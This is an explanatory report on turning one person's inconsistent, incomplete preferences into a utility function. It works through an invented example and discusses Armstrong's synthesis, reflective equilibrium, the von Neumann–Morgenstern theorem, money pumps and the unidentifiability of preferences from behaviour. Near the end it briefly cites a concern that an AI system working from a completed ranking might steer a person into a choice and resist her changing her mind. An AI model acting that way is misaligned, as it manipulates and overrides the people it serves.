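# Turning inconsistent human preferences into one utility function, compared with reflective equilibrium and idealised preferences

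## How one person's preferences conflict, and three ways to put them in order

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or situation above another. Decision theory usually assumes that one person's preferences are consistent enough for a single scale to represent them. But real people's preferences often contradict each other, shift with the wording of a question, and leave out many situations. Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed several ways to put such preferences in order. One is to combine them by a stated rule into a single utility function. Another is reflective equilibrium, in which the person revises her judgements and principles until they fit each other. A third is to replace her actual preferences with idealised ones, which she would have if she knew more and reasoned better.

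Mara, an invented person, has three plans for the next few years: caring for her father (F), keeping her job (J) and studying abroad (S). She discusses them two at a time, in separate conversations, and each time rates the strength of her preference in points. She prefers caring for her father to keeping her job by 6 points, keeping her job to studying abroad by 2, and studying abroad to caring for her father by 1.

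Each of these answers is a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and ranks one thing against another instead of grading a single thing as good or bad. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) puts this in logical terms, as a relation between a person and two things, one of which she prefers to the other. "Mara wants to study abroad" therefore doesn't state a preference, because it leaves out what she would give up.

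A utility function assigns one number to every outcome, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Try to build one for Mara that also respects her points. Put studying abroad at 0. Keeping her job then goes at 2, and caring for her father 6 above that, at 8. But she also said that studying abroad beats caring for her father by 1, which would put it at 9, and it is already at 0. Starting from another number doesn't help. Write u(F) for the number that goes to caring for her father, and so on. Whatever the numbers are,

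(u(F) − u(J)) + (u(J) − u(S)) + (u(S) − u(F)) = 0,

because every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mara's three differences add up to 6 + 2 + 1 = 9.

The directions of her answers are enough to cause the failure, even without the points. She prefers F to J, J to S, and S to F. This is a cycle, and no three numbers can rank the plans that way. If she had instead preferred F to S by 1 point, there would be no cycle, and scores of 8, 2 and 0 for F, J and S would match her ranking. The sizes of her preferences would still conflict, because her other two answers imply a gap of 8 points between F and S. So a person can rank her options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much she prefers one to another.

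A person's preferences can form a cycle even when each comparison makes sense, because a different feature may decide each one. In an example of Schumm's, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other colours are equally nice. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Mara could be doing the same if she focuses on her father's needs in one conversation, money in another, and the years she has left for studying in the last.

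Theorists disagree about whether a cycle is irrational. Many, especially in economics, hold that rational preferences must be transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). Their best-known argument is that a trader could drain money from anyone with a cycle. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that transitivity constrains rational people only in some cases. We can compare the three procedures without settling this, because even if Mara is reasonable, any procedure that produces a utility function has to overrule at least one of her three answers.

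Mara also wants to be more generous. This is a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. It ranks versions of Mara rather than plans, but it can still affect her choice between plans. If caring for her father is the generous thing to do, this wish counts against studying abroad's 1-point lead. How much it should count can't be worked out from her three comparisons.

### Four defects of human values

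Stuart Armstrong, who researched these questions at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wanted to state a person's preferences precisely enough to give them to an AI system as its goal, so he paid close attention to what makes this difficult. In *Defining the ways human values are messy*, Armstrong (2018) describes human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He treats values, morals and preferences as the same thing at the level of ordinary choices, and thinks that people's meta-preferences mark some of them as deeper than others.

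Values are *contradictory* when a person has firm opinions that conflict. Armstrong's everyday example is enjoying food while wanting to get thin; another is loyalty to one's family against more universal values. A commenter on the post, zulupineapple, objected that the food case is just a balance between a part of the person that likes eating and a part that wants to be slim. That seems right for cases like this one, since someone who never changes how much weight she gives each aim will choose consistently, even if she feels torn. Mara's cycle is a worse problem, because no fixed balance between her aims would produce all three of her answers.

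Values are *changeable* in that they shift over time, often predictably, in response to social pressure, a new role in life or new information. Armstrong (2018), in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, describes a dieter who sees himself as a disciplined person who will overcome his weaknesses. As the diet gets more unpleasant, he gives up and comes to see himself as someone who accepts them. An observer could have predicted this change, but the dieter may never notice it, and Armstrong suspects that people miss most such shifts in themselves. Some changes are sensible, such as starting to care about one's weight after it has damaged one's health, so changeability is a problem mainly for someone who needs to know which version of the person to consult.

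*Manipulable* values are changeable values that someone else can influence. Armstrong imagines a person who has hardly thought about liposuction. She will oppose it if the description she hears begins "lazy people can cheat by", but favour it if the description begins "efficient people can optimise by". A clinic's salesman can therefore win her approval by using the second opening.

The remaining defect is that values can be *underdefined*, meaning that someone has no strong opinion and could give very different answers depending on the phrasing or on the category she puts the question in. The liposuction case works only because the person had no settled view to begin with. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017), Armstrong retells a 1950 survey of Americans. When asked first whether communist journalists should be allowed to report freely from the United States,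 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be allowed to do the same from the Soviet Union. When the order was reversed, support rose to 90% for the American journalists and 73% for the communist ones. The figures are second-hand, but they illustrate his explanation well. A few respondents presumably had firm convictions about press freedom or national security, but most had a weaker version of each, and the first question determined which one they thought of.

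Armstrong sees no sharp line between contradictory and underdefined values. A case moves from underdefined to contradictory as the opinions on each side get firmer. Mara's cycle could be either. She may hold three firm views that are inconsistent together. Or her 1-point preference for studying abroad might flip if a friend put the question differently, while her 6-point preference for her father over her job would stay the same under almost any wording. Her numbers are weak evidence for the second reading, but she answered each question only once, so three conversations aren't enough to establish it.

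### Why the underdefined cases are the hardest

In the interview published as the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong calls the other three defects "relatively easy to deal with", though he offers only partial solutions. He says compromise can resolve most contradictions, because very few of a person's preferences are exact opposites. Since values change, one has to choose which moment's values to use, and he thinks it may as well be the present, because enough pressure could turn a person's future preferences into nearly anything. He thinks manipulation can be combated "to some extent" by limiting how far the questioner can influence the answers.

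When a value is underdefined, a person may not have a preference yet. Suppose that a country elects a dubious leader who starts to behave in authoritarian ways. The situation has features of both tyranny, which people should resist, and ordinary democratic politics, which they should put up with until the next election. Armstrong thinks that people who have never considered such a situation have no preference about it, and that any preference they then form will depend on which category seems to fit best and on the order in which they hear the facts.

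He then extends the example to a subspecies bred to be slaves, whose members want very strongly to be slaves but do not particularly enjoy it. Ordinary objections to slavery assume coercion, and ordinary thinking about what is good for people assumes that what they want is fairly close to what they enjoy. Neither assumption holds here. A more realistic case is a nationalist who has always obeyed the laws of his nation, but whose nation changes until he no longer knows what "the laws of my nation" refers to. These cases are difficult because people state their preferences in concepts that combine many features, and in a new situation those features no longer occur together.

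The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes three kinds of incomplete preferences. Sometimes there is a single correct completion, which the person can find by introspection or by working out what follows from what she already thinks. Sometimes several completions are possible and she has no basis yet for choosing between them. Sometimes no completion is available because she can't compare the alternatives, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. In these terms, Armstrong is claiming that underdefined values often have several possible completions. If they had only one, careful reflection would find it, and the problem would just be ignorance. When there are several, somebody has to choose, and that choice is not value-free, as he wrote in 2017.

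Armstrong advises being wary of futures in which moral categories start to break down, because he expects a large loss there to be more likely than a large gain. *Star Trek* would be safe by this test, since the decisions in it depend on concepts its audience already has, despite the advanced technology. Following this advice avoids underdefined preferences but doesn't define them. Armstrong has kept working on a more general form of the problem. AXRP's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses how to extend a concept sensibly to situations unlike the ones it came from, as physicists had to do with mass after special relativity.

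### What goes into each procedure, and what comes out

Armstrong's own proposal, synthesis, combines many of a person's partial preferences with their meta-preferences to produce one utility function. He uses "partial preference" for a preference within a person's mental model that compares situations along one axis and holds the rest fixed. Each has a weight, a number for how much it counts against the person's other preferences. For Mara, the input would include her three comparisons and her wish to be more generous, and the output would give each plan a single number. In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), Armstrong applies the procedure to a simple made-up agent whose preferences are both contradictory and underdefined.

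Reflective equilibrium comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. In the usual version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the input is a person's considered judgements, general principles that might account for them, and the arguments for and against those principles. Considered judgements are moral judgements she makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. The output is a set of judgements and principles that agree with each other, and it need not contain any numbers. Mara might start with the judgement that it would be wrong to leave her father without help, and end with a principle about what adult children owe their parents and a changed view of some cases. Armstrong uses the term more loosely, for a state in which a person's preferences and meta-preferences agree, so his criticisms don't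 automatically apply to Rawls's version.

The idealised-preferences approach starts from a person's actual preferences and replaces them with those she would have under better conditions, usually full information and rational thinking. Greaves and Lederman give the example of Ahmed, who wants to catch the 7pm train and wrongly believes that he must leave home at 6. He prefers leaving at 6 to leaving at 6:30, but would prefer 6:30 if he knew how short the journey was. In Mara's case, the missing fact might be that her employer would hold her job open for a year. Greaves and Lederman also expect the rationality condition to remove cycles in a person's preferences.

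Armstrong wants the result to stay close to the preferences a person holds before any procedure begins, and he counts it against reflective equilibrium if people who start with very different preferences end up with similar ones. Others think that a person who reflects properly may rightly reject many of the preferences she began with. The disagreement is over whether a procedure should preserve as many of the initial preferences as it can, or whether the purpose of reflection is to lose some of them.

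## Why anyone would want a single utility function

Of the three procedures, only synthesis has to produce a utility function. Doing so means overruling some of Mara's preferences, so anyone who wants a utility function for her should give her a reason. The usual justification combines a theorem about what consistent preferences look like with an argument that inconsistent ones cost money. People often treat the two as a single argument, although they establish different things.

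### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome some probability, and a certain outcome is simply a lottery with one prize. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists its four conditions, or axioms. In plain words:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
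- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then X with a small enough risk of Z still beats Y, and Z with a small enough chance of X still loses to Y.

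A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function u represents them, in the sense that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where the o's are the possible outcomes and the p's their probabilities.

In the consistent version of Mara's preferences, caring for her father (F) scores 8, keeping her job (J) scores 2 and studying abroad (S) scores 0. She should be indifferent between keeping her job for certain and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of F and a 3/4 chance of S, because 1/4 × 8 + 3/4 × 0 = 2. The theorem also lets us work backwards. If she is indifferent at those odds, J belongs a quarter of the way up from S to F, and we can place it there without asking her to score anything. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as Wedgwood notes of theorems of this kind in *Must rational intentions maximize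 utility?*, so scores of 85, 25 and 5 would represent the same preferences.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, or that they should. As Thornley points out, exploitation and loss don't appear in it. It also gives no guidance on repairing preferences that break an axiom, so Mara can't use it to decide which of her three answers to drop. And it puts no limit on what she may want, so she would have a utility function even if she consistently wanted her father to suffer.

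### Mara buys back her own plan

A money pump is meant to give a reason to obey the axioms, or at least to avoid cycles. Suppose Mara has arranged to care for her father, and an agent charges her one unit of money for each change of plan. A unit matters less to her than one of her points. She prefers studying abroad to caring for her father, so she pays one unit and swaps. She prefers her job to studying abroad, so she pays another unit and swaps again. She prefers caring for her father to her job, so she pays a third. She now has her original plan and three fewer units of money.

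This version works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. Thornley and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson agree that a fair test must let the person know every offer in advance. If Mara knows the offers, she can reason backwards. She would go back to F at the third offer, so taking the second means ending up with F and paying three fees. She would rather have S and pay one fee, so she stops after the first swap. She has moved to a plan she prefers, and the agent gets 1.

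Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a version that works even if Mara foresees every offer. She starts with F again. The first offer is to pay 1 and keep F, with no more offers to follow. If she declines, she may swap F for J at no charge, and if she declines that, she may swap F for S. She knows that she would take S at the last offer, because she prefers it to F. The middle offer is therefore a choice between J and S, and she would take J. That makes the first offer a choice between paying 1 to keep F and getting J. She prefers F to J by 6 points, so she pays, even though she could have kept F for free by declining all three offers.

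The money pump argument needs a few assumptions, which Gustafsson sets out. One is that a person who prefers X to Y does so by some margin, and would therefore pay something to get X instead of Y. Another is that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, not on what the person turned down earlier. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic version covers only cycles of strict preference. It leaves out, for instance, someone who is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z but prefers X to Z. Mara's cycle is strict, so the classic version does cover her.

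### Stability and portability

Armstrong's reasons for wanting a utility function are more practical. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says he has no special admiration for utility functions and wants a goal that won't drift. An agent that can alter its own preferences has an incentive to remove any inconsistency that repeatedly leaves it worse off, and he thinks this pushes it towards a utility function anyway. If the preferences start out inconsistent, nobody controls where that process ends, so he would rather choose the function at the start.

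His human example is investment bankers, some of whom have trained themselves, through repeated investment decisions, to come close to maximising expected money. The example illustrates the pressure well, but it is slightly alarming, because the bankers seem to have become consistent by caring only about what their work measures. Since pressure towards consistency can easily remove values instead of organising them, there is reason to settle the function early only if the early version is a good one.

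Armstrong's other reason is that he thinks utility functions are easier to move from one agent or situation to another than other kinds of goal. This is part of the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour so that another system can pursue them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), who criticise utility functions, grant something similar in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They accept that a bare list of someone's comparisons would take up enormous space and give little guidance in a new situation, whereas the utility functions people use in practice are compact.

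But we can't use the scores 8, 2 and 0 to work out how Mara would rank a fourth plan, such as paying for a carer and working part-time. For that, her scores would have to depend on features that the plans share, such as her income and the quality of her father's care. How well the scores apply to new plans depends on choosing those features well, not on writing the result as a utility function.

Armstrong adds that without a utility function, a person's choices tend to depend on the order in which options appear. This is his best answer to the most obvious objection to the money pump argument.

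### People notice the cycle and stop

Armstrong himself acknowledges that nobody would go on paying the agent for long. Someone might trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie, and cherry pie for maple pie, but would then see the cycle, find it ridiculous and stop. Markets may also offer some protection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention an argument by Laibson and Yariv that competition eliminates traders who make their living by money-pumping.

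Gustafsson's answer is that the likelihood of exploitation is irrelevant, because whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whether she happens to meet an exploiter. That may be right about rationality, but it gives Mara little reason to worry. Armstrong's point about order gives her more. Suppose she goes along with the agent's first two swaps, notices what is happening, and refuses the third. Where she ends up depends on where she began:

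| Starts with | Swaps to | Stops at | What she said about these two plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | S, then J | J | prefers F to J by 6 |
| J | F, then S | S | prefers J to S by 2 |
| S | J, then F | F | prefers S to F by 1 |

In every row she pays two fees and ends with a plan she ranks below the one she started with. This happens because she refuses the swap that would have taken her back to her starting plan. Stopping after one swap would be better, but the result would still depend on which plan she started with. Noticing the cycle limits what she can lose in fees, but to choose sensibly she also has to decide which of her answers to give up.

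### Any behaviour fits some utility function

So far the utility function has covered three plans, but it could instead cover whole histories, including every offer and every fee. Suppose Mara goes all the way round the cycle and pays 3 in fees. If her utility function gives 1 to exactly that history and 0 to every other way her life could have gone, she has maximised utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point with a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Her behaviour fits a utility function that values apples more than oranges, but it also fits one that gives 1 to that precise sequence of purchases. They add that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as maximising something. If any behaviour maximises some utility function, requiring an agent to have one seems to rule nothing out.

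Gustafsson replies by limiting how finely we may describe outcomes. Two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. In one example, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle, but staying at home makes him a coward only when the alternative is mountaineering. Gustafsson allows "at home and a coward" as a separate outcome because a person may reasonably care about cowardice.

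The same move can rescue Mara. Suppose that keeping her job seems grasping to her when the alternative is caring for her father, but perfectly decent when the alternative is studying abroad. There are now four outcomes, and these scores fit everything she said, including the points:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| J, when it isn't grasping | 11 |
| S | 9 |
| F | 8 |
| J, when it is grasping | 2 |

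The decent J beats S by 2, S beats F by 1, and F beats the grasping J by 6. If all three plans are open to her, keeping her job counts as the grasping J, so the definite answer is that she should study abroad (S), and nobody had to overrule her to reach it.

This answer is right only if the distinction is real to Mara, because one could repair almost any cycle by inventing a distinction. Gustafsson's rule therefore gives the demand for consistency some content, but applying it requires a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, which the theorem doesn't supply.

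Armstrong accepts that utility functions can capture almost any preferences, even ones that look absurdly inconsistent, and treats this as an advantage. If a person really wants her choices to depend on the order of events, he says, she can write that into the function. She then loses nothing in theory by having to use a utility function, though he admits that something may be lost in practice when people construct one. But this defence undercuts the earlier one, because a function that reproduces Mara's trips round the cycle won't protect her from the agent. To get that protection, she has to use a function over a restricted set of outcomes, and then she does lose something.

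### When there is no ranking to find

Perhaps Mara never preferred studying abroad to caring for her father. She may have said "by 1 point" because the person asking wanted a number. The small-improvement argument, associated with the philosopher Ruth Chang, tests for this. Suppose Mara can't say which she prefers, and is then offered S+, which is studying abroad with a small scholarship added. If she had been indifferent between S and F, she would prefer S+ to F. If she still can't choose, she was not indifferent, and her preferences contain a gap.

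Thornley contrasts a choice between two pots of ten dollars each with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to one pot is enough to make someone prefer it, but adding a dollar to the egg or the album may not be. No utility function can represent the second case. If neither S nor F gets the higher number, then u(S) = u(F). Since u(S+) is greater than u(S), it is also greater than u(F), so the function ranks S+ above F although Mara doesn't.

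One could reply that she has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. An observer would find this hard to distinguish from having no ranking, and it is a serious possibility for a decision she has thought about in only three conversations. It is less plausible that ignorance explains every such case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. Citing experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti, they argue that people do have incomplete preferences and that utility functions are therefore approximations at best. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) shows how even aggregate choice data could rule out the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and applies its methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

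If gaps in a person's preferences are reasonable, some apparent inconsistencies are too. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues that framing effects can be rational if we reject completeness. On that view, Armstrong's person with no settled opinion on liposuction can answer differently when it is described differently without contradicting herself.

Wedgwood has a further reason to doubt that rationality requires completeness. The theorems need an infinite set of options, because they include gambles at every possible odds, and a finite mind can't hold infinitely many preferences. Some defenders of expected utility therefore require only that a person's preferences can be extended to a complete and coherent set. There are usually many such extensions, which together give a set of utility functions. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* works out this result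 formally. For Mara, the set might keep F at 8 and J at 2 while S takes any value from 0 to 9. She may then choose F or S, since each is best under some function in the set, but never J. Adding a scholarship worth half a point to S moves its range to between 0.5 and 9.5, which still includes 8, so her preferences still don't rank F against S.

#### Can anyone exploit the gap?

Gustafsson thinks that gaps in preferences are irrational as well. Suppose Mara has F, and there is a gap between F and S. She may swap F for S, since she doesn't prefer F. She may then pay a fee of 1 to swap S for F, provided the fee is too small to make her prefer keeping S. If she does both, she has paid to get back what she started with. Her preferences permit this loss but don't force it on her, so an exploiter couldn't rely on it. Gustafsson argues that it still counts against her, because if a sequence of choices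 is irrational, then one of the choices or the preferences behind them must be irrational too.

Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option that you like strictly less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, once Mara has given up F, she refuses F with a fee. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, because she didn't prefer F with a fee to S. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns this policy into a formal rule for choosing between plans and proves that the rule avoids such losses, even under uncertainty.

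Gustafsson has to reject the policy because it makes Mara's choice depend on an option that is no longer available. This seems to be the main point of disagreement, and Thornley has the better case. By her own standards, Mara loses nothing by remembering what she turned down, and doing so keeps her from paying for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think these results count strongly against Gustafsson's principle that only the options still ahead matter.

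The policy would work less well for Mara's original cycle. In the pump that works even if she foresees the offers, it would make her refuse S at the last offer, because she had already turned down J and prefers J to S. She would keep F without paying, but only by acting against her preference for S over F. Thornley's proof assumes transitive strict preferences for this reason, and Petersen rules out cycles that contain a strict preference. Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't rely on his argument for completeness, which comes later, but his arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity do. So a person can have good reason to remove the cycles in her preferences without having a comparable reason to fill the gaps.

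The policy might still fill the gaps in a person's preferences, one refusal at a time, until she behaves as if she had ranked everything. Petersen answers this worry with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. When unforeseen options keep appearing, some of the gaps can be filled, but Petersen proves a permanent limit on how much. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule only moves all the gap-filling to the start, when the agent picks its plan. Mara could tolerate that, since she could have picked either plan.

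How to handle gaps in a person's preferences under uncertainty is still disputed. Suppose a coin toss has put the egg in one of two sealed boxes and the album in the other, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers the same chances of the same prizes as the right, plus a dollar. Yet however the coin landed, the person does not prefer the left box's contents to the right's. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must still prefer the left box. On their view, incomplete preferences can still require a person to make particular choices.

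Armstrong designed his synthesis to always reach a result because he is interested in stability, so it has to fill any gaps in a person's preferences. He once constructed an alternative from a class of utility functions, to model an agent whose preferences depend on the order of its choices, but he says he would never seriously suggest building it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a danger in filling the gaps, because an AI system that treats one career as the best for somebody might steer her into it before she has formed any preference between the careers. If Mara picks studying abroad, she can still think that caring for her father would have been no worse. A system working from a completed ranking would treat the question as settled and would have a reason to stop her from changing her mind.

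## What counts as a person's preference in the first place

This report has so far treated Mara's answers as her preferences, but people sometimes say things they don't mean. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices instead, assuming that people choose what they most prefer. But Mara also makes mistakes, and an observer can't tell from her behaviour alone which of her choices were mistakes.

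### One choice, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a strong version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as two components. The *reward function* assigns a number to every action in every situation, according to how much she wants it. The *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes her biases and mistakes as well as her skill at getting what she wants. An observer sees only the behaviour, and has to find a planner and a reward function that would together produce it.

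Suppose that Mara can either care for her father (F) or keep her job (J), and that she chooses F. Here are three explanations:

| How she chooses | Reward for F | Reward for J |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Takes F whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

All three predict that Mara chooses F. On the first, she wants to care for her father and does so. On the second, she would rather keep her job but reliably does the opposite of what she wants. On the third, she doesn't care either way and would have chosen F whatever she wanted. A planner that ignores the rewards is compatible with any rewards, which proves the general result that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

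Watching Mara for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer complete knowledge of what a person would do in every situation, and all three explanations still fit. The perfectly rational Mara gets a reward of 1 for whatever she would do in each situation and 0 for everything else. The perfectly perverse Mara gets -1 for those same actions and 0 for everything else, and always picks the worst action. The indifferent Mara behaves the same way without preferring any action to another.

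Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that no way of acting on Mara's behalf is safe. Whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The perverse Mara sounds absurd, and one would expect a preference for simple explanations to rule her out. Scientists often rely on this preference, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

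By this measure, the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original. We can start with the planner and reward function that correctly describe Mara, including all her biases, then put a minus sign in front of the reward function and have the planner reverse the rewards before using them. The two changes cancel out, so the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Mara wants her father to be well or to suffer.

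The other explanations in the table are even simpler, and are close to the minimum length. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Mara's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Adding "she does this whatever the rewards are" or "she wants to do exactly what she does" makes that description only slightly longer.

The correct explanation is probably longer, because it must also separate a person's aims from their mistakes. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct explanation of one buyer's bids would have to include how much the digits added to each bid, which we can't tell from the bids alone.

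Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of the correct explanation. They cite evidence that people's judgements about rationality vary, such as Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because even if the correct explanation were the simplest, its reversal would be nearly as simple.

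Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't easily identify the correct explanation. Program length depends on the programming language, and the correct explanation might be one symbol long in a suitably odd language, but only someone who already knew the correct explanation could design that language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table but still allow mixtures of them.

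Yet people work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, not learned by observation, about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, and liken their result to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. So Mara's preferences can still be known under the theorem, but anyone who infers them is relying on assumptions that her behaviour can't confirm.

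### Preferences inside mental models

A person's thoughts contain information that her behaviour doesn't. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob has been playing as if he has them, but Alice calls instead of folding. She may be trying to win Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win.

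Both motives can lead to the same action. Suppose winning the hand is worth 1 to a money-loving Alice, losing −1 and folding 0. If she goes by the cards, she might put her chance of winning at 95%, so calling is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and she calls. For an Alice in love, the values of winning and losing are swapped. If she goes by Bob's confidence, she might put her chance of winning at only 20%, so calling is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and she calls too. Anyone who could read her thoughts would see whether she was studying the cards or Bob, and whether she was hoping to win.

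Armstrong's own proposal starts from this idea. He locates preferences in people's mental models, the small pictures of a situation that they use when judging that one thing would be better than another. His example in the Future of Life Institute interview is someone who is going to the cinema and would like to take a friend. Her model contains the film, herself, and the friend's presence or absence. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting her judgement. This is a partial preference, both because it is only one of her many preferences and because her model covers only a small part of the world.

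Armstrong prefers mental models as evidence of what people want over choices and statements, which can both mislead. People who lie generally know that what they are saying differs from what they are thinking. If Mara tells her father that she would love to stay while picturing the next three years with dread, Armstrong would treat the dread as better evidence of her preference.

Counting these judgements as preferences is a normative assumption, and Armstrong accepts that nothing in the world forces anyone to make it. The assumption gets round the theorem because the theorem is about behaviour. Oddly, it also implies that two people who would act identically in every situation could have different preferences because they think differently. Those who believe that mental states depend only on the overall pattern of inputs and outputs will reject this.

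Only the relative weights of partial preferences matter, so the 6 points by which Mara prefers caring for her father to keeping her job are meaningful only in comparison with the other weights, 2 and 1. The weights are essential to Armstrong's method for combining preferences and meta-preferences.

### Asking without steering

Mara has at most a few of these models in mind at once. Learning about the rest requires asking her, which can create a preference that wasn't there before. Armstrong therefore relies on what he calls one-step hypotheticals, brief questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind. Mara's preferences at a given time include the answers she would give if asked such questions then. Armstrong would allow "Imagine that you and your family are in space", but not a long description that could win her over as she listens. He also excludes answers that someone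 could get from her only with drugs or brain surgery.

Nobody will ever ask her most of these questions, so the definition depends on millions of answers she would have given. A person could also create a loophole by saying that she wants to prefer anything she hears a convincing argument for. Taken literally, this would let in the long persuasive speeches the rule is meant to keep out. Armstrong accepts such conditional preferences only when a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate her, is enough to meet the condition.

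Keeping questions short reduces steering but doesn't eliminate it. The liposuction salesman's two openings are both short enough to qualify as one-step questions, and they produce opposite answers. If both answers count, the person has two conflicting partial preferences about liposuction. That is a fair record of her inconsistency, which the procedure that combines her preferences must then resolve.

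One-step questions can also be about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world in which plants are conscious. Armstrong gives the answers less weight because people have no experience of these situations and their concepts may not fit them. Sometimes the answer rests on a factual mistake, as when somebody expects achieving a goal to satisfy her for years, although people usually get used to their successes. Armstrong makes clear that his method imposes the lower weight, even if the person is completely certain of her answer. A believer who has organised her life around reaching heaven could reasonably complain that the method discounts what she cares about most.

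### Working out what a thought is about

All of this requires a way to tell what a person's thoughts refer to. Alice's thoughts would reveal her motive only if we could tell which of them were about the cards. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. It also leads to another version of the perverse Mara, because someone who mistook the brain state that means "better" for the one that means "worse" would reverse all of Mara's preferences.

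Armstrong proposes testing each interpretation by how well it predicts. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he considers a pattern of brain activity that might refer to rabbits. If it does, it should help predict whether a rabbit is nearby or whether the person is about to mention one. If someone thinks a pattern means hunger, but it appears only when the person is having sex, the interpretation is wrong. One could cheat by picking a very complicated feature of the brain that happens to match rabbits, so he also wants to limit which features are eligible.

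We can't use prediction to distinguish between things that always occur together. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and can't tell whether it means a rabbit or an attached part of one. Armstrong replies that a concept comes with a web of connotations, meaning the other ideas that normally accompany it. When people think about ordinary situations, it makes little difference which of these linked ideas a thought refers to. He admits that interpreters will add some of their own judgement, but thinks this is mostly harmless because people interpret one another so similarly. The evidence that Americans and Indians explain behaviour differently suggests that he may be too optimistic, at least across cultures.

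Nobody can yet read preferences from a brain this way, so Armstrong would use indirect evidence, such as what people say when they have no reason to lie. For Mara, this probably means treating her three answers as evidence of what she was picturing, not as the preferences themselves.

### When a concept comes apart

The connotations of a concept don't always occur together. People who prefer "natural" products usually assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. If a new food is healthy and non-polluting but comes from a laboratory, it is unclear whether the preference applies. Armstrong suggests replacing it with separate preferences for healthy, traditional and non-polluting products, which are easier to apply in unfamiliar cases. Someone who opposes genetic modification might accept the same crop if farmers had produced it by selective breeding, depending on whether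 she objects to the technique or to that kind of tampering in general.

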